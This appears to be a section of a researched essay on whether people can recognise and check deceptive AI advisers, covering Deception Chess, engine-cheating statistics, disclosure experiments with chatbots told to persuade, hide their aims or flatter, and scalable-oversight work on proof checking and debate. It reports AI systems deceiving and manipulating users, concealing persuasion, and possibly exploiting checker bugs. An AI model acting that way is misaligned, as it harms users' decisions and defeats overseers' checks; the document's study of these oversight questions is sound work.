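In the first position, readers could only study a fixed exchange of arguments. At least three chose the weaker move, including the strongest player, rated 2100. The failure was mild because the two moves were close in strength. One reader, who estimated his rating at about 1450, first favoured the truthful adviser. But he couldn't check the long sequence of moves it gave, and he noticed that it had left out a strong continuation. He took this for deception and changed sides, though Willis had missed the continuation by accident. Another reader leaned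 towards the right move for a reason unrelated to the arguments. The move looked less natural, so he guessed that Willis had got it from an engine.

In the second position, readers could question the advisers. One reader asked both about several lines of play. He then pretended to trust neither and to be choosing between two moves of his own, which he asked each adviser to compare. He ended up 75 percent confident in the deceptive adviser and played its move. According to Stockfish, this left him the equivalent of two pawns behind, while the truthful adviser's move would have put him two pawns ahead. He would have done better to ignore both advisers and play either of the moves he had pretended to consider, which would have kept the game level.

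His questions had failed because he asked about the wrong replies. The reply that exposed the deceptive move's weakness was a pawn capture, which he had accepted as harmless and never asked the truthful adviser about. Even after seeing the engine's evaluation and following the play for six moves, he could not understand why his opponent was winning.

### Influence that shows over many moves

Chess officials face a version of the recognition problem when they suspect that a player is secretly taking advice from an engine. A single excellent move doesn't prove cheating, because anyone can find one. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the method the international chess federation uses, which checks for signs of engine help across many moves.

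Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, describe how it works. For each position, an engine scores the leading candidate moves. A model fitted to millions of games then estimates the probability that a player of a given strength would choose the engine's favourite. If one move is clearly best, most players will find it, so matching the engine there counts for little. Adding up these probabilities gives the number of matches to expect from an honest player. The test statistic is

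z = (actual matches − expected matches) / √(sum of p(1 − p)),

where p is the probability of a match in each position and the denominator is the standard deviation expected by chance.

Suppose an honest player would match the engine's move half the time in every position, and a suspect matches it 60 percent of the time. Over 100 moves, the suspect has 60 matches instead of the expected 50. The standard deviation is 5, so his z-score is 2. Over 400 moves, he has 240 matches instead of 200, and the standard deviation is 10, so his z-score is 4. Officials usually want a z-score of about 4 because they watch so many players. Among 10,000 honest players, about 230 would score above 2 by chance, but probably none would score above 4.

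The savings adviser's user could try something similar. If people like her chose the option that saved more money 50 percent of the time, and she chose it 60 percent of the time, she would also need about 400 decisions to reach a score of 4. Someone choosing a career or a home makes far fewer decisions than that. Even in chess, Regan says 100 games in a year is a lot for both professionals and amateurs.

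She would also need a reliable baseline. Regan's comes from millions of games, and he can use an engine to find the move the suspected helper would have favoured. Few users know how thousands of similar people decide without an adviser, though a company or a researcher might. A person's own past decisions are a poor substitute because people change. Turk and Polson warn that a chess player who has improved without cheating can look suspicious when compared with his old games.

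An adviser that intervenes only when it matters would be even harder to detect. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) set two engines of about 1500 strength against each other and let a far stronger one choose a few moves for White. One well-timed move raised White's average score from 0.51 to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. A single move at a random moment barely raised it.

Regan's score is the same whether a player finds good moves in easy positions or hard ones, so Turk and Polson designed a test that also accounts for when those moves occur. They tried it on simulated 40-game matches in which the suspect made 40 moves per game. The test had almost no chance of catching a player who took help on five or fewer moves a game, but it caught 79 percent of those who took help on twelve. Help on one or two moves can decide many games and still leave too little evidence for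 either test, so a clean result does not show that a player had no help.

### How large a head start the weaker side needs

Predicting a chess game from the stronger side's goal of winning works only if that side's advantage in skill outweighs any disadvantage it starts with. Games at odds, in which the stronger side begins without one of its pieces, test how large that disadvantage can be. In 2020, the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo, which played without a knight, 5–1, according to the title of a report in Gwern Branwen's *‘AI chess’ directory*. A 2023 online essay used odds games to argue that great intelligence does not guarantee victory from a bad enough position. Its author had found that Stockfish could not reliably beat him when it played without its queen.

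Engines trained for odds games soon undermined that example. Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will find the best replies, so when it is far behind it passes up moves that would work against a human. The developers of the engine Leela Chess Zero first adjusted it to account for weaker play. They then trained versions of it to play without particular pieces against programs that imitate people. Kaufman, who helps run these versions, reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the special training made them much stronger than the adjustment alone had.

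Deeper search helps engines playing at odds only up to a point. *Search-contempt* (2025) puts the limit at around 800 positions a move for an engine without its queen and 20,000 for one without a knight. Beyond that, the engine plays more like an ordinary one and does worse at odds, because it finds the answers to its own traps and stops setting them. A method that keeps the engine's model of its opponent suitably weak raised its rating against people by about 150 points. Skill in these games includes knowing what a person will overlook. Miller and colleagues expected a hostile oracle to need that knowledge too.

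Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which the engine played without a rook against people with an average rating of 2166. Each person had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while the engine moved quickly and played up to twelve games at once. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Everyone who beat it scored at least 97 percent for accuracy, and some people lost with scores above 90 percent. The organisers estimate that, at this speed, the engine would be evenly matched with a person rated about 2400 if it gave up a rook, or about 2600 if it gave up a knight.

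Time to think made a large difference to the human players. Max made his worst mistake when he was hurrying. In blitz games, with three minutes a side plus two seconds a move, the engine without its rook won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. The organisers compared its results at the two speeds and estimate that the extra time in the slower games improved strong human players' performance by about 600 rating points.

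The engine also seems nearly unbeatable in blitz when it gives up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 such games. In the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge*, the best result reported so far was 8 points out of 30. A reader objected that blitz games are weak evidence because players can easily make careless errors in them.

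With a large enough head start, even a beginner can win. Gillen (2025) collected results for many handicaps in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*. He thinks they exaggerate the engine's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap. One of his readers, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games in his life, beat the engine after several attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. He exchanged pieces whenever he could, until the engine had so few possible moves that he could check each one for danger. The winners in Jerusalem also simplified their positions. In both Deception Chess games, the honest adviser urged the player to exchange pieces, and the dishonest ones talked him out of it.

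## Experiments that disclosed an adviser's interest

Alex and Max both knew that at least one of their chess advisers wanted them to lose, so nobody can say how they would have played without that knowledge. Larger experiments have compared people who were told about an adviser's interest with people who were not.

### Human advisers

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore paid people to estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance, and advisers who had examined it closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was too high. The researchers revealed the incentive for high estimates to some estimators and hid it from the rest.

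| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | about $16 | about $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical. Their estimates were about $3 below the advice when they didn't know about the incentive, and about $6 below it when they did. But advisers whose incentive was public raised their suggestions by $4, so the estimates still ended up slightly higher than without disclosure. The researchers suggest that these advisers felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned, and that they inflated their figures to offset the discount they expected. In the cheap-talk model, the saver's correction for a known bias is right on average because she also knows the adviser's strategy. The estimators corrected too little, knowing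 only the direction of their advisers' bias.

A person can also distrust advice and follow it anyway. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments. In some of them, people chose between two lotteries, and their adviser received a bonus if they chose the worse one. When advisers disclosed the bonus, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing could look like an accusation of dishonesty, and it would cost the adviser the bonus. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private.

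People may find it less awkward to refuse a chatbot than to refuse a person. A chatbot can exaggerate to offset a disclosure only if it has information that people have seen one.

### A bank that gains from the choice

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, told people that an adviser's owner had an interest in their decision, but not which decision the owner wanted. Each investor received 100 units of experimental currency in each of six periods, decided how much to pay into an index fund every time, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9 percent of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3 percent.

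Of these investors, 1,200 discussed the choice with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini that was instructed to promote one of the two providers, picked at random. Half of them saw it described only as an AI adviser. The other half learned that it belonged to their bank, and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. Other investors had human advisers and knew that these advisers could also earn a bonus.

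| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person, bonus disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professional, bonus disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7 percent chose the better fund. The chatbot therefore helped or harmed people a great deal, depending on its instructions. The disclosure made no detectable difference to either effect, though the measurement is too imprecise to rule one out. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the best estimate is that disclosure saved fewer than 1 investor in 100 from choosing it, but the true number could be as high as 8 or 9.

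An investor could have guessed which fund the bank wanted her to choose, even though the disclosure left this out, because a bank's chatbot was unlikely to recommend a fund that earned the bank nothing. She still could not have known which fund was better, since the one the bank preferred might have been good for her too. The recommendation contained no information, because the researchers had chosen it at random. Across both chatbots and both kinds of promotion, about 63 percent of investors chose the better fund, almost the same as without advice.

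### One multiplication for each fund

The investors could have checked the recommendation themselves. Both funds track the same index, so growth multiplies the money in each by the same factor, and the better fund is the one that leaves more of each payment after fees. From a payment of x, A leaves (x − 2) × 0.91 and B leaves (x − 6) × 0.97.

| Payment per period | A leaves | B leaves | Better fund |
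|---|---|---|---|
| 45 units | 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 | 39 × 0.97 = 37.83 | A |
| 100 units | 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 | B |

The two funds are equal at a payment of about 66.7 units. A is better below that amount and B is better above it, however the index performs. Every investor had the figures needed to detect the bad advice with one multiplication for each fund. Few seem to have questioned the chatbot for long, since the most common number of messages was one.

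They also had little to gain from checking. The index grew by 18 percent a period on average, and 400 units were worth £1. An investor who paid in 45 units and chose the wrong fund lost less than 4 pence on average, and one who paid in 100 lost less than 6. Someone choosing a real pension would have a better reason to check, because the same mistake would cost her 2 or 3 percent of her savings. The experiment shows that people didn't check when checking was easy but gained them little, and it is weaker evidence about what they would do with more at stake.

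The chatbots also swayed investors who tended to choose well without help. Of those for whom B was better, 87.7 percent chose it without advice, but only about 48 percent did so when either chatbot promoted A. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many people prefer the lower percentage fee, which favours B. Among investors for whom A was better, only 28.1 percent chose it without advice. If the successful investors were relying on this preference, they had no calculation to set against the chatbot's argument for the other fund.

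Investors also rated how much the advice had influenced their choice, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.39 for both the neutral chatbot and the bank's. It was 2.83 for lay advisers, who did have less influence, so people had some sense of how much advice had affected them. But nobody asked investors whether they thought the bank's interest was behind the advice's effect on them, so the ratings don't show whether they recognised the bank's influence.

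### Labels on the promoted products

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, went further and showed people exactly which products their adviser was promoting. The 2,012 participants, who all regularly read e-books, each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. For each person, the researchers randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored.

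Some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to one of five leading language models. In the mildest version, the model listed a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In three others, it tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. In one of these three, people were warned in advance and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book. In another, the model was instructed to hide what it was doing.

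| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. The persuasive chatbot raised this by about 41 percentage points, and the warning and labels lowered it by 5.7 points, a reduction that was not statistically significant. The researchers' interval runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so disclosure might have undone more than a third of the persuasion or none of it. Some of the difference could also have another cause, because the people who saw labels took part in a February 2026 study and those who didn't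 took part in a separate one in January.

The detection score of 35.1 percent may understate how many people knew which books were sponsored. After choosing, people said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. If they had, they named the products they thought the system favoured. Their score was the share of these products that really were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Someone could have seen every "Sponsored" label and still scored zero because she thought the chatbot had treated all the books fairly.

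Without labels, participants had more trouble noticing bias than identifying the promoted products. Only 22.3 percent of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but when they named the promoted products, they were correct about 80 percent of the time.

The labels also drew attention to the sponsored books, which the chatbots praised, but the strongest predictors of success were the caveats and flat descriptions the chatbots gave the other books. A reader who saw "Sponsored" beside one title had no comparable sign that the chatbot was underselling the other four. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed a book's status without seeing the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. The models used much the same techniques with labels as without, except that with labels they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

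People's choices after the experiment support this explanation. Before learning its purpose, they could keep their book or exchange it for $1, and 30 to 39 percent kept it, with no significant differences between versions. The researchers then explained the experiment and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasive versions, including the one with labels. If the labels had already told people all they cared about, fewer people should have changed their minds in that version.

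But most people who had kept their books still did so, which may have been sensible. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these books were no worse on average than the others. A reader who learned that a chatbot had steered her towards a novel could reasonably decide that she still wanted to read it. People had much less reason to resist here than in the fund experiment, where following a hostile recommendation always cost money, so the small effect of disclosure on their choices is not clearly a failure to protect them.

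### Seeing the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave people by far the fullest disclosure. They asked each of 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom for their views on one of 60 policies. Each person then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and gave their views again afterwards. They instructed the chatbot, which was based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, to persuade with facts and evidence and to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

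One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card and a banner explaining that the chatbot was an AI system, roughly what a new European rule requires. A third group saw the same card with four additions: the position the chatbot would argue for, a quotation from its instructions, the kinds of evidence it would use and a notice that it would hide its purpose. Everyone who saw a card had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds. During the conversation, a banner reminded the third group that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion".

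Support for the policy, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the full disclosure. The label probably failed because people already knew what it disclosed. In the group that saw no label, 98 percent knew that they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

The researchers explain the effect of the full disclosure with the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. According to this model, people know something about how others try to persuade them, and they respond differently once they recognise an attempt. A disclosure should therefore help if it reveals an aim or tactic people had missed, and do little if the aim was already obvious.

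The answers fit this explanation. To measure persuasion knowledge, the researchers asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the chatbot had been trying to influence them, that they had been aware of this, and that they could tell which strategies it was using. The full disclosure raised the average rating by 0.57 compared with no disclosure. It also made people argue more with the chatbot in their heads, and 15.5 percent openly disagreed with it in their messages, compared with 7.1 percent of those who saw no disclosure. People who saw the full disclosure did not become significantly angrier than those who saw only the AI label. They wrote slightly more messages than the others, so they did not leave early.

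Even so, 21 percent of the people who saw the full disclosure did not remember it correctly afterwards. Allowing for this, the researchers estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion by about 8.6 points among people who took it in.

A smaller change of opinion is not necessarily better, because if the chatbot's evidence was sound, people who discounted it learned less than they could have. The researchers took the chatbot's instructions from earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which about 62 percent of GPT-4o's claims under those instructions were accurate. A good judge would have accepted the accurate claims and rejected the rest. The disclosure gave people a reason to be on guard but no way to tell which claims were inaccurate, and the reported change in attitude can't show whether they managed to distinguish them.

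The change might also be smaller simply because people who have just read that a chatbot's goal is to change their opinion don't like to admit that it succeeded. The experiment recorded what people said about policies and did not ask them to act on it.

### Comparing the three disclosures

| Study | What people learned | Effect on recognition | Effect on choice or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greubel and colleagues | The bank gains from their choice, but not from which choice | Self-rated influence of the advice stayed at 3.39 out of 5 | Optimal choices went from 87.2% to 90.0% when the chatbot promoted the better fund, and from 34.4% to 35.2% when it promoted the worse one; neither change significant |
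| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot promotes some books, and which ones | Detection score rose from 17.9% to 35.1% | Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%; not significant |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's position, its method and its instruction to conceal its aim | Persuasion knowledge rose by 0.57 on a 7-point scale | Average shift in opinion fell from 12.6 to 6.3 points |

By the best estimates, disclosure reduced each chatbot's effect by about 3 percent for the harmful fund advice, 14 percent for the books and one half for the policies. The studies involved different kinds of decision (a choice between funds, a choice of book and an opinion about a policy) and each measured recognition in its own way, so these figures don't establish that people resist better the more they know. None of the studies measured what people would have done if the adviser had not had its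 goal.

Some of the difference may come from the subject of the advice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence some participants' decisions about public policy, finance or health, while a comparison group read cards that favoured one side. No participant learned the model's goal, so the study doesn't test disclosure. But the model's influence varied by subject and country, so a disclosure that works for British policy debates might be less effective for investments, even with the same wording.

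Knowing which way the chatbot was pushing can't be all that mattered, because readers who saw labels knew which books it was promoting and still chose them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card also described the chatbot's method and revealed that it would hide its purpose, which might make people suspicious whatever the purpose was. The researchers acknowledge that they tested these elements only as a package, so their study can't separate the effect of knowing a chatbot's goal from the effect of knowing its method. Separating the effects would require showing different groups only the position, only the method, or only the instruction to conceal.

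### Noticing that something is wrong

Akbulut and colleagues compared a model explicitly instructed to use manipulative tactics with one that had only a hidden goal. How often the model used such tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. Someone who had not been told of an adviser's interest, and who counted suspicious remarks to detect manipulation, could therefore badly misjudge how much a conversation had influenced her.

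Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found something similar in a smaller experiment with 233 people. Each participant considered three imaginary situations, either purchases or emotional difficulties such as a personal conflict. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI assistant. One assistant tried to help, another secretly aimed to steer them towards a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of hidden aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

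In the financial situations, people moved to a harmful option in 28.3 percent of cases with the helpful assistant, 61.4 percent with the assistant that had only the hidden aim, and 59.6 percent with the one that also used the tactics. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8 and 62.3 percent for the first two.) In the emotional situations, the figures were 12.8, 42.3 and 41.5 percent. The tactics added little or nothing to the effect of the hidden aim.

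But the tactics did make the assistant more conspicuous. Nobody asked the participants whether the assistant had an ulterior motive, but some mentioned signs of one in their comments. In the financial situations, none of those with the helpful assistant did, compared with 13.2 percent of those whose assistant had a hidden aim and 28.9 percent of those whose assistant also had the tactics. A user who looked only for recognisable tricks would have spotted the assistant with the tactics more easily than the one with only a hidden aim, though the latter was just as harmful. In all three groups, most participants found the assistant helpful.

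Like the manipulation study at Google DeepMind, this experiment had no group that learned the hidden aim. It shows the influence that disclosure would have to counteract, at least in imaginary situations where a harmful choice had no real consequences.

### Warnings about flattery

An adviser can influence people through a tendency rather than a particular aim. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified.

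One group saw no label, and a second read only that the chatbot was AI. A third also read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth read all of that and a sentence about harm to relationships and wellbeing. Everyone then rated the chatbot and said whether they had been in the right and whether they should apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship.

Both warnings about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective, with reductions between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. People felt as well understood by the chatbot as before. Neither warning significantly changed how right they thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The researchers mention another 2026 study, by Marvel and Ju, in which warnings also failed to reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produced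 in political discussions.

The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not far below the reductions in perceived objectivity. Before the study, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. Their intervals rule out a benefit of that size in only one of the four comparisons, the effect of the stronger warning on willingness to repair the relationship, so the warnings may have helped in ways the study was too small to confirm.

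Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that general warnings may fail because people believe that flattery works on others but not on themselves. The warning used was that the chatbot may agree with people when they are wrong, and someone who thinks she was right about a quarrel will see no reason to apply that to her own case. The label on a sponsored book refers to that particular book. For a warning about sycophancy to be as specific, she would have to be told that the chatbot had instructions to take her side whatever she had done.

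### If the adviser were far more capable

In the fund experiment, the capability gap is easy to measure. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini neutrally for the better fund, it chose correctly in 99 percent of 1,000 trials, compared with 63.7 percent for people on their own. But anyone with a calculator could have found the better fund in a minute. In the other experiments, it isn't clear that the adviser knew more than the person about what mattered to the decision. A reader knows her own taste, and someone who has quarrelled with her sister knows things about the sister that a chatbot doesn't. The policy experiment did not measure who understood the policies better. These chatbots were persuasive, but a person could have evaluated all of their advice with some effort.

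The fund experiment comes closest to comparing stronger and weaker advisers, because lay people, professionals and the bank's chatbot all worked under similar disclosures. Subtracting the second column of the fund results from the first shows how far each could move investors. The difference was 31 percentage points for lay people, 44 for professionals and 55 for the chatbot, so more persuasive advisers kept more influence despite the disclosure. But no human adviser had an undisclosed bonus, so we can't tell whether disclosure protected people less against the more persuasive ones.

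A larger gap would probably make partial discounting less effective. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept their chatbot from finding out which disclosure a person had seen, so it argued the same way with everyone. An adviser that knew people would discount its arguments by half could push harder or choose arguments they wouldn't discount. The advisers in the coin experiment did this with ordinary human abilities, and in Liu and Sinchaisri's model, an adviser who can predict the discount cancels it completely.

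Persuasion would probably become harder to recognize too. In the book experiment, hiding the persuasion halved the chatbot's detection score, but it also reduced the chatbot's influence beyond chance by about half. A more capable adviser might be able to hide its persuasion while losing less influence.

Refusing a known opponent's advice outright, by contrast, makes more sense the stronger the opponent is. Disclosing both the goal and the gap might therefore work better as the gap grew, at least against an adviser wholly opposed to her. In the fund experiment, investors who ignored the chatbot and chose as people did without advice would have gained almost 30 percentage points when it promoted the worse fund and lost about 25 when it promoted the better one. On harder decisions, they would lose more by ignoring good advice.

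None of these studies can show which effect would be larger, because none of them varied both the skill gap and the disclosure. A chess experiment could do this by giving players of similar strength advice from engines rated 200, 1,000 or 2,000 points above them, and telling only half of the players the engine's goal. That goal would have to overlap partly with the players' own, because players who knew that the engine was trying to make them lose could simply ignore it. An engine whose goal was a draw would help a player who was losing and hold back one who was winning. A player who knew this goal exactly would still have to judge whether she was winning or losing before deciding whether to take the engine's advice.

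## Checking advice that could not have been foreseen

The chess player whose engine plays for a draw would not need to know its goal if she could check its moves herself. People can often check an answer they could never have found. Few people could say which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to give 10,403, but anyone told they are 101 and 103 can confirm it in a minute. The product is the same whether the adviser's goal is to help or to harm, so someone who can check an answer can reject a bad one without knowing that goal.

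### A proof that nobody had foreseen

The clearest case so far comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and had no accompanying paper.

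*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the next day on four grounds. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, contains a statement of the hypothesis that experts had carefully vetted. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checking programs, some by outside developers and in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

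None of these checks required anyone to understand the proof, so mathematicians knew it was correct before they could explain it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own checks at the University of Waterloo also found no errors. By 22 November he had written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of AI systems, but it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

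Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Such a check establishes that a statement follows from accepted axioms, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is above 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the theorem becomes false if it is written as a claim about natural numbers, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with accompanying Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed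 could easily have assumed so.

The checking program might also be faulty. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI systems became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that some people feared a system might exploit a bug in Lean instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner has not seen a system do this unless someone told it to. He wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof. That checker comes with a proof, based on set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

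Even a perfect check of an answer does not show whether the question was the right one to pursue. Suppose an AI system supplied only correct proofs but chose which theorems to prove. It could draw mathematicians towards some subjects and away from others, even though every proof passed the check. They could contest any false claim, but the checks would not help them recognise this influence.

### Checking part of an argument

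A person without a proof checker may still be able to test a few parts of an argument that is too long to read. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when this is enough. In its example, an AI system tells a conference organiser that her schedule has no conflicts, and she checks one requirement at random, such as whether a speaker is free at the time given. If the schedule breaks only one of 200 requirements, she has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the problem, and she would need to check nearly all of them to be confident of finding it.

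Random tests work far better when any error is likely to show up in whichever test the user picks. Suppose an adviser multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 100 rows and 100 columns, and says that the product is C. Recomputing the product by the ordinary method takes a million multiplications. The user can instead write down a column of 100 random zeros and ones, multiply B by the column and A by the result, and compare this with C times the column. The two results always match if C is correct, and differ at least half the time if even one entry is wrong. Each test takes at most 30,000 multiplications, and a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five tests with a new random column each time.

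She can't foresee the adviser's answer, but she can check it with random numbers. The adviser can't predict these numbers as long as she picks them after it has answered. Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit on her chance of accepting a false claim holds whatever strategy the adviser uses, so she does not have to know its strategy or goal.

But people make mistakes, so each extra test adds another chance that a true claim will be wrongly rejected. If someone carries out each test correctly 98 percent of the time, a true claim has about a 90 percent chance of passing five tests, but only a 67 percent chance of passing twenty. Breaking an argument into small steps also doesn't always make it easy to check. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgements of the same step varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

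### Four kinds of advice

Most advice can't be tested with random numbers, but it can be sorted by how a person can check it: by proof or calculation, by a quick trial, only by a distant outcome, or only by a judgement that the adviser may have shaped.

Suppose an adviser tells a borrower that a 15-year loan will cost her less in total than a 25-year one. She can calculate both totals herself, and knowing the adviser's goal won't change the result. But if she knows the adviser's goal is to get her to borrow, she may think to ask what it would cost to wait and save instead. Knowing the goal might also prompt her to check the totals, although such knowledge seems to have had little effect on the investors who could have compared their two funds with one multiplication each.

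An adviser might tell a baker whose loaves are too dense to use a particular flour and let the dough rise overnight. By the next day she will know whether the bread is better. If she also knows that the adviser's owner sells the flour, she has reason to test an overnight rise with her usual flour next. But a quick trial can't reveal harm that comes later, such as when the adviser recommends a disastrous lease after months of excellent recipes.

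A landowner who is advised to plant Douglas fir may wait fifty years for the result, and even then she will have only one plantation and nothing to compare it with. She could test the adviser's knowledge by asking what it would have recommended for woods planted long ago, but it might answer well and still mislead her about her own land. Learning that the adviser's owner sells fir seedlings could therefore be very useful. It would give her a reason to seek a second opinion, though it wouldn't show that oak would grow better.

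The cellist who became a lawyer can judge the advice only by feelings that the adviser may have shaped. She knows its goal was for her to be glad, so she has reason not to rely on her gladness, but knowing the goal doesn't give her another way to judge the advice.

A person most needs to know the adviser's goal when she can't check its advice. In those cases, knowing the goal gives her a reason to be careful but doesn't let her work out what to do.

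### One adviser or two

The landowner could also ask someone to argue for oak. To study whether this helps, researchers have compared "consultancy", in which a judge hears one adviser who may be arguing for a wrong answer, with "debate", in which two advisers argue for opposite answers.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Each question had two possible answers. The advisers, copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, had the full story and could quote from it, and a program marked genuine quotations. A lone adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often judges chose the right one.

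| What the judge heard | Human judges | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposed advisers | 88% | 76% |

The judges could see which answer a lone adviser wanted them to choose, but this didn't help them, because the adviser would have argued for that answer whether or not it was right. The researchers made lone advisers more persuasive by having them write several arguments and send the most convincing one. This made the language-model judges less accurate, whereas making both sides of a debate more persuasive made them more accurate.

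People still did much better with one unreliable adviser than with none, probably in large part because of the genuine quotations. In a separate test with language-model judges, removing the quotations lowered accuracy with either one adviser or two, and showing the quotations without any arguments raised it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions in each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro advised judges that were mostly weaker language models. Debate again beat consultancy, but it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the advisers had a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, the benefit was small or absent.

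In one version, a lone adviser argued for the answer it thought was right. On written questions with no hidden text, it chose correctly 84 percent of the time, and the judges found it as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. A judge who always agreed with it would be right 84 percent of the time but miss all its mistakes. Adding an opponent made the judges much better at noticing wrong answers and a little worse at accepting right ones.

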